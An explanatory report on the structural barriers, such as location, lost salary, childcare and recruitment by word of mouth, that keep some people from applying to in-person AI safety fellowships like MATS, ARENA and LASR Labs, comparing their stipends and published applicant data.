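# Structural barriers to applying for in-person AI safety research programs

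## What do in-person AI safety research programs ask of the people who apply?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. A common way into the field is a training program, one to five months long, in which students and people from other professions work alongside AI safety researchers. Most of the well-known programs run in Berkeley, California, or in London, where the field's organisations are concentrated. The people a program admits are usually called fellows, and in an in-person program they must work from a set office for all or most of its length.

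A physicist or software engineer who wants to move into AI safety has usually published nothing in the field and knows nobody in it who could recommend them. The programs offer to fix these problems. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the largest programs, says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. LASR Labs, in London, tells applicants they will leave with a finished paper to show employers.

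Organisers report that most of their alumni go on to work in AI safety. MATS counts 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. LASR Labs reports 90% for its earlier cohorts, and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, reports over 80% for the first cohort of its *Astra Fellowship*. These are the organisers' own counts, with no comparison group, and programs that accept a few percent of applicants pick people who might well have found such jobs anyway. Still, the figures help explain why people who want these jobs apply.

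### Three kinds of program

The shortest programs are taught bootcamps. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming and machine-learning skills needed for safety research to about 30 people at a time. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The following weeks cover transformers (the design behind today's language models) and ways of studying what happens inside them, then reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, and then how to build tests for AI models. In the last week, each participant does a small research project. Early in the course, participants program in pairs on most days, with help from teaching assistants. ARENA expects them to attend all but the optional week because the parts of the material depend on each other. It covers housing, food and travel but, unlike the other programs, pays no stipend (a fixed payment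 for living costs).

A mentored research fellowship expects applicants to already have most of those skills and gives each fellow a research project. At MATS, each fellow works on an independent project under an experienced researcher. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and get unstuck. They usually hand in a research plan midway and present their results at a final symposium. Some then stay on for a funded extension of 6 or 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received.

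LASR Labs fellows spend the first week reading and criticising possible projects. LASR Labs then sorts them into teams of three or four, and each team has 12 weeks to write and submit one paper under a supervisor. Past fellows have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with ten years at Google. Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a similar range, from an 18-year-old student to a software engineer with 20 years' experience. So both programs admit people in mid-career, who usually have a salary to give up, but neither description includes how many.

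AI companies run fellowships of their own. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows choose among project ideas pitched by its researchers, then work with those researchers for four months towards a public result such as a paper. Anthropic also uses the fellowship to recruit. Over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time, and it lists interest in a full-time role there among the signs of a good fit, though it doesn't guarantee offers. Fellows mostly use public tools and openly available models rather than the company's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot fellowship in April, also without access to its internal systems.

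### Place, length and hours

The table gives the terms for one cohort of each of seven programs. Where a program has run several cohorts in this period, the table shows the latest one announced.

| Program | Place | Length | Weekly hours | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | London | 4–5 weeks | No figure; whole program expected | 5 Oct to 6 Nov 2026 |
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | 40 (20 by exception) | 19 Jan to 10 Apr 2027 |
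| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | Full-time | 11 Jan to 9 Apr 2027 |
| Pivotal | London | 9 weeks | Full-time | 29 Jun to 28 Aug 2026 |
| Astra, run by Constellation | Berkeley; London for some UK-based fellows | 5 months | Full-time | 14 Sep 2026 to 5 Feb 2027 |
| Anthropic | Berkeley or London; remote within the US, UK or Canada | 4 months | 40 | From Jan 2027 |
| OpenAI | Berkeley; remote allowed | Nearly 5 months | 40 | 14 Sep 2026 to 5 Feb 2027 |

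Two entries come from second-hand copies. The exact days for Astra are from Granted AI, a grants directory that reproduces Constellation's page, and the weekly hours for OpenAI are from Scholars World, a scholarship site that reposted the application details.

Both company programs accept some remote fellows, so neither meets the strict definition of an in-person program. The table includes them because they require the same full-time months as the others and many of their fellows work from the same offices. Six of the seven programs use one or both of two sites. ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal all work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office in Shoreditch, where Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* also places its UK-based fellows. OpenAI's Berkeley fellows work at Constellation, and Anthropic uses a Berkeley workspace that Constellation runs. The seven programs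 therefore offer fewer than seven separate chances. Someone who cannot be in Shoreditch for two months or more cannot attend either LASR Labs or Pivotal, and the same obstacle will probably rule out Berkeley too.

Start dates matter less than program length because several programs repeat. Anthropic runs several cohorts a year, and in its posting for the economics and policy stream, it invites people who cannot start in January or stay the full four months to apply anyway and explain. MATS will consider late arrivals and early departures for people with urgent prior commitments. These exceptions are made case by case, so people have to apply before they know whether they will get one.

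Application dates can be a problem for people who need more than one program. ARENA's alumni often go on to MATS, LASR Labs or Pivotal, so a beginner might sensibly plan to take the bootcamp first and use it to win a fellowship. In autumn 2026, however, MATS closed applications for its January cohort on 6 September and LASR Labs closed on 20 September, while ARENA began on 5 October. Participants had to apply to these fellowships before the bootcamp began or wait for a later cohort. The bootcamp and fellowship together take about four months in a hub, in two blocks with a gap between them, plus 6 to 12 months for those who take an extension. MATS lets fellows do the extension remotely if their mentor agrees.

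### What makes a condition a structural barrier

A structural barrier is a condition of a program that stops or deters someone for reasons other than ability or interest, such as money, distance, a job or childcare that fills the working day, or the lack of a legal right to work in the country. A selection criterion is a condition organisers use to identify something they want in a fellow. If two people are equally good at research and equally keen to do it, a condition that still lets one through and stops the other is a structural barrier.

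Programs can list requirements about skills alongside requirements about personal circumstances. Anthropic lists two things candidates must be: fluent in Python, and available to work full-time on the program for four months. Fluency in Python directly affects whether a fellow can run the experiments, while being free for four months depends mostly on a person's savings, employer and household. Likewise, ARENA's coding assessment tests a skill that participants will use on the first day, but a person's freedom to live in London for 13 weeks does not indicate how well they would do the research at LASR Labs.

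Organisers may have good reasons for conditions that are also barriers. Pair programming needs two people working at the same time, and a team of four with 12 weeks to write a paper gains something from sharing a room. MATS makes the argument most directly, saying that a core part of its program comes from day-to-day contact with the cohort and others in the field. If that is right, the office is part of what fellows receive. Requiring people to attend in person still excludes equally able people who cannot move, whether or not the benefit is worth that loss.

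Some requirements help organisers assess applicants but are harder for some capable people to meet. Full-time availability is partly a test of intent, since a person who clears four months for a fellowship probably does mean to change career. But doing so is much harder for a parent with a mortgage than for a new graduate. Constellation asks for at least two references and encourages applicants to include one from its own network when possible. A referee the organisers know can vouch for someone in terms they trust, but people who have never lived near a hub are less likely to know such a referee, however good they are.

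An exception to a requirement can also hold some applicants to a higher standard. MATS will cut the weekly commitment from 40 hours to 20 for "exceptionally strong candidates with significant concurrent responsibilities". An applicant who can't work 40 hours because they look after a parent therefore has to be exceptionally strong to get in, while other applicants only have to meet the ordinary standard.

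### Where people drop out

A program can lose a suitable person at six points. They may never hear of it, decide not to apply, give up partway through the application, be rejected, turn down an offer, or leave before the end.

Programs rely heavily on word of mouth to attract applicants. ERA:AI, which runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, asks readers to encourage others to apply because, it says, a recommendation makes people more likely to apply even if they already know of the program. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. Neither publishes data on how well this works. Recommendations pass between people who know each other, so they probably reach a software engineer in Lagos or Lima later than one in London, if at all.

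Organisers also worry about people who hear of a program and rule themselves out. Pivotal, which typically accepts around 3% of applicants, concedes that such rates sound intimidating but argues that they should not determine whether someone applies. LASR Labs and Anthropic use nearly the same sentence to urge people from underrepresented groups not to exclude themselves too early. Both refer to research on imposter syndrome, the habit of doubting one's own competence, without citing any. Such encouragement can help people who underrate their ability, but it does little for those who rightly conclude that they cannot leave their children for three months.

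Pivotal shortened its application form for the mid-2026 cohort after concluding that the time needed to apply was a meaningful part of the burden for many people.

Successful applicants then have limited time to prepare. MATS sends offers in early to mid-November for a 19 January start, which leaves roughly nine to eleven weeks. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July for a 14 September start, which left about seven weeks. In that time, a person with a job has to negotiate leave or resign, make arrangements for their home and family, and in some cases get a visa. Those who cannot do so turn the place down, or accept and leave early.

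Organisers can observe people only from the third of these points, when someone begins an application. From then on they have names, forms, test scores and replies to offers, and they could ask people why they withdrew. They have no record of someone who read the dates, thought about their salary and closed the page.

A program can therefore have equal acceptance rates but unequal access. In a hypothetical example, 100 people in London and 100 in Nairobi would suit a program equally well, but 40 apply from London and only 10 from Nairobi. The organisers judge everyone by the same standard and admit 10% of applicants from each city. Four people from London get places and one from Nairobi does, entirely because fewer people in Nairobi applied.

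## Who is missing from these programs, and how could anyone tell why?

Programs publish some information about the people they admit and very little about anyone else. ARENA describes its cohorts in unusual detail. It chose 31 people from about 280 applications for ARENA 6.0, its September 2025 bootcamp. Three deferred to the next bootcamp and one took a job instead, which left 27.

Seven of the 27 were undergraduates or master's students, and four were doctoral students or had recently finished. Six were software engineers, three were data scientists, one worked in cybersecurity and one already did AI safety research. ARENA lists the remaining five only as "other". The group came from the UK and the rest of Europe, the United States, Israel, Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea. The youngest was an 18-year-old student, and the oldest was a 53-year-old who had worked in software,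 management consulting and academia.

People in mid-career and people who live in Kenya can get in, but it is harder to tell how often they do. An age range gives only the youngest and oldest ages, so a cohort of 25 people aged 23, one student aged 18 and one consultant aged 53 would have the same range of 18 to 53. ARENA's closest figure to a count of experienced people is the six participants who had worked professionally as software engineers for more than a year.

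MATS is larger and has released more numbers. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, gave some from memory in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded shortly before MATS closed applications in January 2026. The median fellow was 27, the youngest 18, and the oldest in a recent cohort between 55 and 60. About 20% had no bachelor's degree and about 15% had a PhD. The remaining fellows, roughly two-thirds, had a bachelor's degree but no PhD, a group that could include both first-year doctoral students and engineers with 15 years of experience.

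MATS also says that roughly half its fellows are international and that it accepts all nationalities. That figure doesn't show how many fellows moved from abroad to attend, because a Brazilian doctoral student at Berkeley and a Brazilian engineer in Recife could both count as international, though only the engineer would have to move.

### The applicants MATS can see

MATS has also analysed its own application data to help design its next selection round. The analysis, MATS (2026), is unsigned and looks like an internal working document that happens to be public, but it's the best evidence available on who applies to any of these programs. The table draws on MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers four cohorts up to summer 2026 (cohort 10.0). The last two columns give the share of applicants whom mentors judged good enough to take on, which MATS had to estimate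 for the first two cohorts.

| Cohort | Applicants who gave a gender | Women among them | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10.0 | 1,373 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two, and the differences are small enough to be chance. Selection therefore explains little of why women are a minority among those who pass. Most of the gap was already there when the applications arrived. (Equal pass rates don't quite prove equal treatment, since the women who apply might be stronger on average than the men, but they make a large bias at this stage less likely.)

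Women's share of applicants has risen by about seven percentage points over the four cohorts. MATS says it can't separate the effect of its own changes from changes in who is interested in the field. Nearly four in ten applicants to the latest cohort didn't give their gender, so the rise could also partly reflect who answers the question.

Changes in applicants' education are harder to interpret. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in 9.0, then fell to 8% in 10.0. The four education levels add up to only 75% in cohort 10.0, compared with at least 98% in earlier cohorts, so MATS probably changed how it counted.

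MATS could run the same comparison for age, years of work, dependants and country of residence, which matter more for this report than gender or race, which the analysis covers. The results would show whether people who are older or live farther away are already missing when selection begins, as in the Nairobi example.

No comparable figures on age, gender or years of experience turned up for LASR Labs, Pivotal, Constellation's Astra fellowship or SPAR, a part-time online research program. LASR Labs and Pivotal describe the range of people they have accepted, but these descriptions have the same weakness as ARENA's age range. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited how 17 programs evaluate themselves and found that LASR Labs has published neither a retrospective nor an impact report.

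### What people far from the hubs report

Another approach is to ask people who want to work in the field what gets in their way. An AI safety community organiser in Australia and New Zealand held 35 interviews of about an hour each and grouped the answers into 15 barriers. The organiser then asked people to score how much each barrier had held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Of the 37 people who responded, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. The table gives average scores for the barriers closest to what in-person programs offer or demand, for all respondents, for the 13 in governance (work on policy and rules for AI) and for the 21 in technical research.

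| Barrier | Everyone | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paying jobs | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Lack of good local training programs | 2.49 | 2.77 | 2.33 |
| Lack of strong local networks | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| Financial limits, such as unpaid time off to learn | 2.24 | 2.92 | 1.90 |

A lack of local jobs ranked as the biggest barrier overall. That limits how much changing the programs can improve access, because a fellow from Perth could finish a fellowship in London and still have no job to go home to. Money ranked ninth of the 15 barriers. Technical people, whom most in-person programs train, rated it just under "somewhat" on average. Their biggest complaint was the lack of mentorship, and fellowships provide mentorship.

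The gap between governance and technical people on money is the largest in the table, at about one point. The governance group has 13 people, so a single respondent moving from 0 to 5 would shift its average by 0.38. One such change could account for most of the 0.44 gap on local training. The gap on money would take nearly three, so it's more likely to be real, though it could still be due to chance.

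The survey has other limits. The organiser had no training in social science, spent only a few hours on the write-up, and was looking for barriers that a local organisation could remove, including by opening shared offices in Sydney and Melbourne. The respondents chose to take part and had all found the field already, and nearly half had jobs in it. The organiser asked about careers in general, so a high score for local training doesn't establish that anyone turned down a place in London.

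### Barriers that interlock

Several people who tried to enter AI safety in mid-career have described the attempt on the field's online forums. One, an editor in Russian-language media for 15 years before moving to the United States, complained that the usual path (take a course, go to events, produce something visible, volunteer, get noticed) suits a student with few commitments. Someone with a family and a job has to fit all of it around them, often in a second language, without knowing anyone who could explain which projects are worth joining.

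The editor argues that these barriers interlock, so removing one still leaves a person blocked by the others. Some are also easier to overcome than others. A person can make up for an unfamiliar degree by publishing good work, but can't build a network in a distant city alone or create savings by trying harder.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 mid-career people would make good fellows. Money alone stops 10 of them from applying, childcare alone stops another 10, and 40 face both problems. Raising the stipend would let 10 more people apply, and so would paying for childcare, but doing both would let 60 more apply. An organiser who tried each change alone, in separate years, would see a small effect each time and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that neither problem was serious.

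Real barriers probably aren't so tightly linked. A large enough stipend can ease several at once by paying for childcare, flights and a visa, though it can't provide a legal right to work or make a partner willing to move. The editor presents the argument as one person's experience, and nobody has measured how many people face several barriers together.

A former machine-learning researcher who had moved into game development wrote that having a family ruled out a move to the Bay Area or London. They had also failed technical interviews at AI safety organisations and had a funding application for independent research rejected, so it isn't clear that a program close to home would have changed the outcome. A professional from outside research described watching talented people spend months learning, networking and volunteering before giving up, and suspected that the field selects for people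 who can get through a long period of uncertainty. Another forum member wondered whether that was partly appropriate, since work in a field that depends on a few donors will remain uncertain.

Because people who post on these forums already know the field and care enough to write about it, their accounts are poor evidence of how common the barriers are. The accounts are still good evidence that the barriers exist and of how it feels to face them.

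### Why a young cohort proves little

A median age of 27 fits the idea that full-time work far from home keeps older people out. It also fits several other explanations.

Advertising is one reason some people are missing. ARENA says it advertised ARENA 6.0 in relatively narrow channels because it wanted people who already knew something about the subject. It used the job board of 80,000 Hours (a careers charity), established AI safety chat groups and its own mailing list. A 45-year-old engineer who reads none of these would not have seen the program advertised, and so would not have considered the cost of five weeks in London.

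Competition could also explain the ages of people in these programs. ARENA noticed that undergraduates did exceptionally well in its 2025 selection, and it took four, up from one in the previous cohort. Kidd thinks young people have an advantage because they have spent more of their time with the newest AI tools. He also says that fellows with research experience do much better at MATS, which ought to favour older applicants, so selecting for ability could make a cohort younger or older.

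Some experienced people may also not need a program. Kidd says AI safety organisations always have jobs for the strongest candidates, and a senior engineer who can get one directly has little reason to spend three months on a stipend first. Some of the missing mid-career people could already be working in the field. Others may not want to change career.

The makeup of ARENA's two 2025 cohorts differed even though the program's terms stayed the same. ARENA selected 33 people from about 350 applications for ARENA 5.0, which began in April, and 28 attended. Eleven of them held or were working towards a doctorate, compared with seven in the September cohort, although ARENA describes the two bootcamps as essentially identical in structure. In a group this small, a shift of three or four people could come from who happened to apply, so a similar shift after a change of terms would be just as hard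 to interpret.

Surveys of participants can't show who is missing or why, because they leave out everyone who stayed away. In a MATS alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 30% of respondents said they would have come for no stipend. The survey reached only people for whom the stipend, then $4,800 a month, had been enough, so it can't show how much money matters to people who needed more.

When organisers act on participants' feedback, they also miss the people who couldn't attend. Participants in an earlier ARENA bootcamp said that a month's notice was too short, so ARENA gave the next cohort six weeks. But that feedback came from people who had managed with a month's notice, and those who couldn't might have asked for three months.

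### Data that would separate the explanations

Declined offers are the easiest place to start. MATS reports making 126 offers for summer 2026 in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* and counts 108 acceptances in *Stream–applicant matching*. If those figures cover the same offers, 18 people, or one in seven, turned a place down. At ARENA, nine of the 64 people selected for the two 2025 cohorts did not attend as planned, also one in seven. The published figures give a reason for only one of these 27 people, who took a job before ARENA 6.0.

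Organisers would need to ask people why they turned down a place, because a refusal doesn't always point to a barrier. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who was accepted by five mentors in 2024 but chose another opportunity. A parent who declined because they couldn't arrange childcare would look the same in a table of acceptances.

According to Kidd, MATS recently accepted 4 to 5% of those who filled in its first form, and 6.5 to 7% of those who also completed the applications to individual mentors. These rates imply that about a third of people who began the process never finished it. Some may have lost interest or found another job. MATS could begin to find out why people stopped by emailing them an optional question, with lack of time, dates, money, visa and family among the possible answers.

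According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, 569 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before and about 1,640 had not. Mentors ranked 15% of the returning applicants and 6% of the first-time applicants. Repeat applicants are therefore common among those ranked, but people with little spare time may manage only one application. MATS has the names of people who applied once and never returned, so it could ask them why.

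Organisers could get a more direct test by comparing applications before and after a program changes its terms. MATS, for example, cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24. If the share of applicants with jobs had fallen but the share of students had not, that would have suggested that pay affected who applied. The data MATS has since released starts one cohort later, so it can't show whether this happened.

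Before-and-after comparisons also can't isolate a cause when several things change at once. Completed applications to MATS rose from 1,296 for cohort 9.0 to 2,210 for cohort 10.0. MATS also moved to a central application review for cohort 10.0, and Kidd said around then that it had only just started to advertise. If MATS had also raised its stipend that season, nobody could have told which change brought in the roughly 900 extra applications.

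Other funders already collect basic data about their applicants. The Heising-Simons Foundation has asked all applicants to its 51 Pegasi b Fellowship, a program for astronomers, for demographic details since the 2018–19 round. Answering is optional, and staff don't look at the answers until they have chosen the fellows. The foundation uses the answers to judge whether its outreach works. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, publishes applicant data every year. Its latest report covers more than 36,000 applications over two years and includes data on age, disability and education. An AI safety program could do the same and add questions about dependants, current employment and country of residence.

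Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs she audited had published follow-up of rejected applicants. She proposes comparing people just above the acceptance line with people just below it to learn whether the programs affect people's careers. That would measure the effect of being accepted, but it would leave out anyone who never applied. Kidd replied that MATS exists mainly to get strong people into the field as fast as possible. An organiser with that aim can fill every cohort with strong people without finding out who didn't apply.

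People who never apply are harder to reach, but ARENA could reach some of them through its mailing list. It could send a random half of the list an advertisement that mentions help with childcare costs, send the other half the usual one, and count how many people in each half apply. Anyone admitted who needs the help would get it, whichever version they saw. Because the split is random, a large difference in applications would have to come from the offer.

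The difference would need to be large. If about 100 people from each half would normally apply, chance could easily produce a gap of 25. Perhaps 10 mid-career parents from each half would normally apply, so the offer would have to nearly double that number before anyone could be confident that it had worked. A program of ARENA's size couldn't learn much from one round, but several programs running the same test over a few years could. The test still wouldn't reach people who had never joined a mailing list about AI safety.

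## What does a place cost someone who already earns a salary?

Programs publish what they pay, so money is the easiest barrier to measure. The table below shows weekly pay and what it would come to over a full year, with housing, food and travel in separate columns. Anyone whose salary is higher than the annual figure takes a cut in pre-tax pay during the program.

Some of the weekly figures are converted from amounts published for other periods. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, and Constellation pays Astra fellows $8,400 a month. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) lists nine-week stipends of £6,000 for fellows and £8,000 for senior fellows. A dash means that a program's published terms don't include the information.

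| Program | Pay per week | Same rate over a year | Housing | Food | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | None | None | Free | Free | Free, plus visa costs |
| MATS | $1,600 | $83,200 | Free | Free weekday lunch and dinner | Free |
| LASR Labs | About £1,150 | £60,000 | Fellow pays from stipend | Free | Free flights |
| Pivotal | About £670 (senior: £890) | £34,700 (senior: £46,200) | £2,000 for fellows from outside London | Free weekday meals | Free |
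| Astra | About $1,940 | $100,800 | – | Shared daily meals | – |
| Anthropic | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300, by country | $200,200, £120,100 or C$223,600 | – | – | – |

Anthropic pays more than twice as much as MATS in dollars, but a fellow who moves to Berkeley has to pay rent out of that. Fellows who move for Astra also have to pay rent out of their stipends. Constellation gives those in Astra's strategy stream $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences, but this doesn't help with the move. In London, LASR Labs pays about 70% more per week than Pivotal pays an ordinary fellow. For people who move, Pivotal's housing money narrows the gap, bringing its support to about £890 a week against LASR's £1,150.

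MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 and will pay $19,200 for 12 weeks in winter 2027, a 28% increase. It pays its ten-week autumn cohort $5,000 a month, which matches the summer rate if a month means four weeks. At 40 hours a week, the winter stipend comes to $40 an hour, the same rate MATS paid before its 2023–24 cut, though inflation has since reduced what that rate buys.

LASR Labs paid £11,000 in summer 2026, and its next cohort will get 36% more for the same 13 weeks. Because the two cohorts also have the same location and format, LASR Labs could check whether higher pay attracts more applicants who have jobs. Pivotal paid £5,000 in mid-2025, before it introduced the two grades.

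### An engineer and a researcher

A software engineer who earns $150,000 a year would give up about $34,600 in gross pay over twelve weeks away from work. MATS pays $19,200, so the engineer would end up about $15,400 short. A researcher who earns $20,000 a year, perhaps a doctoral student or a university lecturer in a country with low academic pay, would give up about $4,600 for the same stipend and come out about $14,600 ahead. Both would also get free housing, travel, and weekday lunches and dinners.

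The next table repeats the calculation for three other programs, assuming both people would take unpaid leave or resign. It leaves out the value of housing, which ARENA and MATS provide and the other two don't.

| Program | Time away | Engineer on $150,000 | Researcher on $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Loses $14,400 | Loses $1,900 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | Loses $15,400 | Gains $14,600 |
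| Astra | 5 months | Loses $20,500 | Gains $33,700 |
| Anthropic | 4 months | Gains $16,700 | Gains $60,100 |

The engineer earns more as an Anthropic fellow than at work, even after paying, say, $3,000 a month for a room in Berkeley. So changing career through a fellowship doesn't have to mean a pay cut. Anthropic can afford to pay this much partly because it also recruits staff through the fellowship, and a nonprofit that trains people for other employers may not be able to match it.

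The researcher seems to gain a lot from a place, but someone in that position may not be able to take one. Anthropic won't sponsor visas, for example, so a researcher abroad would first need the legal right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

### What the stipend leaves out

Someone who leaves for Berkeley still has to pay rent or a mortgage at home. If the engineer pays $2,500 a month, that comes to about $6,900 over 12 weeks. They would have paid this anyway, but it now takes 36% of the stipend, where it used to take 20% of the salary. MATS provides free housing, so the engineer doesn't also have to pay rent in Berkeley, but they still have to pay for the home they left unless they can find a tenant for three months.

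Benefits are harder to price. Americans who resign usually lose their employer's health insurance and have to buy their own. Anthropic gives its fellows some benefits, which vary by country, but the other five programs don't list health insurance or a pension among their benefits. If the engineer's employer pays 4% of salary into a pension, the engineer loses another $1,400 over 12 weeks away.

The engineer would have paid tax on the lost pay, so the real loss is smaller. At a 30% tax rate, the $15,400 comes to about $10,800. But MATS describes its stipend as a private grant and warns fellows that they may owe tax on it in the country where they are resident. A fellow whose employer usually deducts tax may therefore need to set money aside for a later bill.

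The largest cost may come after the program. MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into its extension, so about a quarter finish after 12 weeks, though some of them will already have a job. Anthropic says over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, so many did not. If the engineer resigned and then needs three months to find work, they lose another $37,500 in salary, more than twice the loss during the program, for a total of about $52,900.

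The average cost is a poor guide to this kind of risk for a household. If the engineer had a one-in-four chance of a three-month search, the average cost would be about $9,400, but the family would lose either nothing or $37,500. A family with two months' savings can't take that chance.

Fellows who do well can lose more income by staying for an extension. MATS pays a stipend and housing during the extension, but if the weekly rate stays at $1,600, a 12-month extension costs the engineer another $66,800 in gross pay. The engineer might accept that for the sake of a good job at the end, even though it means 15 months on a lower income instead of three.

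### Lost income and money up front

High earners and people without savings therefore need different kinds of help. The engineer's main problem is lost income. The researcher's pay goes up, but they may need money before the first payment arrives.

A researcher who earns $20,000 a year makes about $1,670 a month before tax. If a flight, a visa fee and a few things for the trip come to $1,500 in December, the researcher needs almost a month's pay weeks before the program starts. Programs that promise to cover travel don't always explain whether they book the ticket or refund it later. ARENA promises to cover "expenses incurred" in getting a visa, which sounds like a refund. A refund is worth as much in the end, but the researcher has to be able to buy the ticket first.

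An advance would solve this at little cost to MATS, which would be paying the same money a few weeks earlier. *Unpaid and Underpaid Internships* (Holt-White and Cullinane, 2025), a study for the Sutton Trust, a British social mobility charity, recommends that employers advance the first month's pay to interns who have to move and have no savings. The main risk is that someone takes the advance and drops out.

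Covering lost income costs far more. MATS's latest rise of $4,200 cut the engineer's shortfall by roughly a fifth, from about $19,600 to $15,400. For a cohort of 108, the number who accepted places in summer 2026, that rise costs about $450,000. Giving everyone in the cohort enough to close the rest of the gap would cost another $1.7 million, and much of it would go to students and recent graduates who weren't giving up a salary.

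Some programs avoid this by paying senior people more. Pivotal, for example, pays them an extra £2,000. PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, ran a six-week residency with Iliad in early 2026. The residency covered mathematics and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and paid between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority. The top rate, $2,500 a week, is equivalent to a salary of $130,000 a year. *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026) lists a single rate of $3,000 a month, with accommodation, for PIBBSS's longer fellowship.

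Seniority is only a rough guide to what a person gives up. A professor on paid sabbatical may lose no income, while a 28-year-old nurse with two children may lose an income the family depends on. The PIBBSS residency was aimed mainly at people with a doctorate and adjusted pay to research experience. An engineer with 15 years in industry could have a high salary to replace but little research experience.

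Even a stipend that rises with seniority may cover only part of the lost salary. An engineer in Britain on £80,000 gives up about £13,800 over Pivotal's nine weeks. The stipend leaves that engineer £7,800 short as an ordinary fellow and £5,800 short as a senior fellow. The extra £2,000 might persuade someone who was nearly ready to go, but it probably won't change much for a person with a large mortgage.

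### What research on unpaid internships can add

There is little research on how pay affects who enters AI safety programs, but there is some on internships, where people also accept low pay now for a better career later. In a December 2024 survey for the Sutton Trust, 55% of British graduates aged 21 to 29 from middle-class backgrounds had done at least one internship, compared with 36% of those from working-class backgrounds.

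Among graduates who had not done an internship, 26% of working-class graduates said they couldn't afford to, compared with 15% of middle-class graduates. The groups were closer on location, with 23% of working-class and 21% of middle-class graduates saying there were no internships near home and they couldn't relocate. So the two groups differed much more on money than on location, at least within Britain.

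Most people who worked for nothing, or only for expenses, had someone to support them. Parents gave money to 40% of them, up from 26% in 2018, and 39% lived with family or friends for free. Only 29% used savings from earlier work, down from 37%.

From 2018 to 2024, the share of internships that paid at least the minimum wage rose from 27% to 37%, but the gap in participation between social classes widened from 12 percentage points to 20. Holt-White and Cullinane found that middle-class interns had gained most from the growth in paid places, and that interns got only 11% of places by answering an open advertisement, compared with 20% through family or friends with a contact at the organisation. AI safety programs advertise openly but also rely on word of mouth. If they raise stipends without reaching new people, the extra money may mostly go to people who would have come anyway, like the 30%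 of surveyed MATS alumni who would have come without a stipend.

The survey is only a partial guide to a bootcamp like ARENA. Its most relevant question was whether graduates could have taken an unpaid internship in their dream job after university. A third said no, including 41% of working-class and 32% of middle-class graduates. ARENA is also attractive and unpaid, and its length is fairly typical of the entirely unpaid internships, 57% of which lasted more than four weeks.

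But ARENA provides housing and food, while an unpaid intern in London usually has to find both. In BBC News' *Unpaid internship access 'unfair' to working class, students say*, a 20-year-old student from West Lothian, Scotland, describes turning down placements because she couldn't stay in London. ARENA's housing would have solved that problem. If the pollsters had asked about an internship with free housing and meals, probably fewer than a third would have said no.

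The age of the people surveyed also limits the comparison. A 45-year-old with a mortgage is unlikely to move back in with parents but is more likely to have savings than a new graduate, and it isn't clear which matters more. Interest also seems to fall with age, since 64% of graduates aged 21 to 24 would consider an internship now, compared with 49% of those aged 25 to 29. Older people may care more about the lost pay, or they may be settled in a career.

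The legal argument against unpaid internships hardly applies to ARENA. Under British law, interns must get at least the minimum wage if they count as workers, which broadly means that they have to turn up and do work for the organisation in return for some reward. ARENA participants do exercises for their own benefit. The UK government's *Government response to Making Work Pay* repeats a promise to ban unpaid internships, except those that are part of an educational or training course. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Unpaid internships* (2026), the government doesn't plan to introduce the ban for now and will rely on better guidance and enforcement. The question for ARENA is therefore whether people can afford to come.

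### Five weeks without pay

ARENA says it aims to ensure that "finances do not present a barrier to any candidates". Its terms come close to achieving that for a student on holiday with no job and no rent, who can fly to London, live there for five weeks and go home having spent almost nothing.

The terms cover the cost of being in London but not lost income, so they work less well for people with jobs. The engineer loses $14,400 in five unpaid weeks at ARENA, nearly as much as in 12 weeks at MATS. An engineer who does both, as many ARENA alumni do, loses about $29,800, not counting any gap between the programs. The researcher loses $1,900, more than a month's pay, and may still owe rent at home. People whose employers give them five weeks of paid leave lose nothing, but few can take that much at once.

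Working people attend ARENA, such as the engineers and data scientists in its September 2025 bootcamp, but ARENA hasn't published how many of them were on paid leave, on unpaid leave or between jobs. Only those on unpaid leave would show that people can manage without their salaries.

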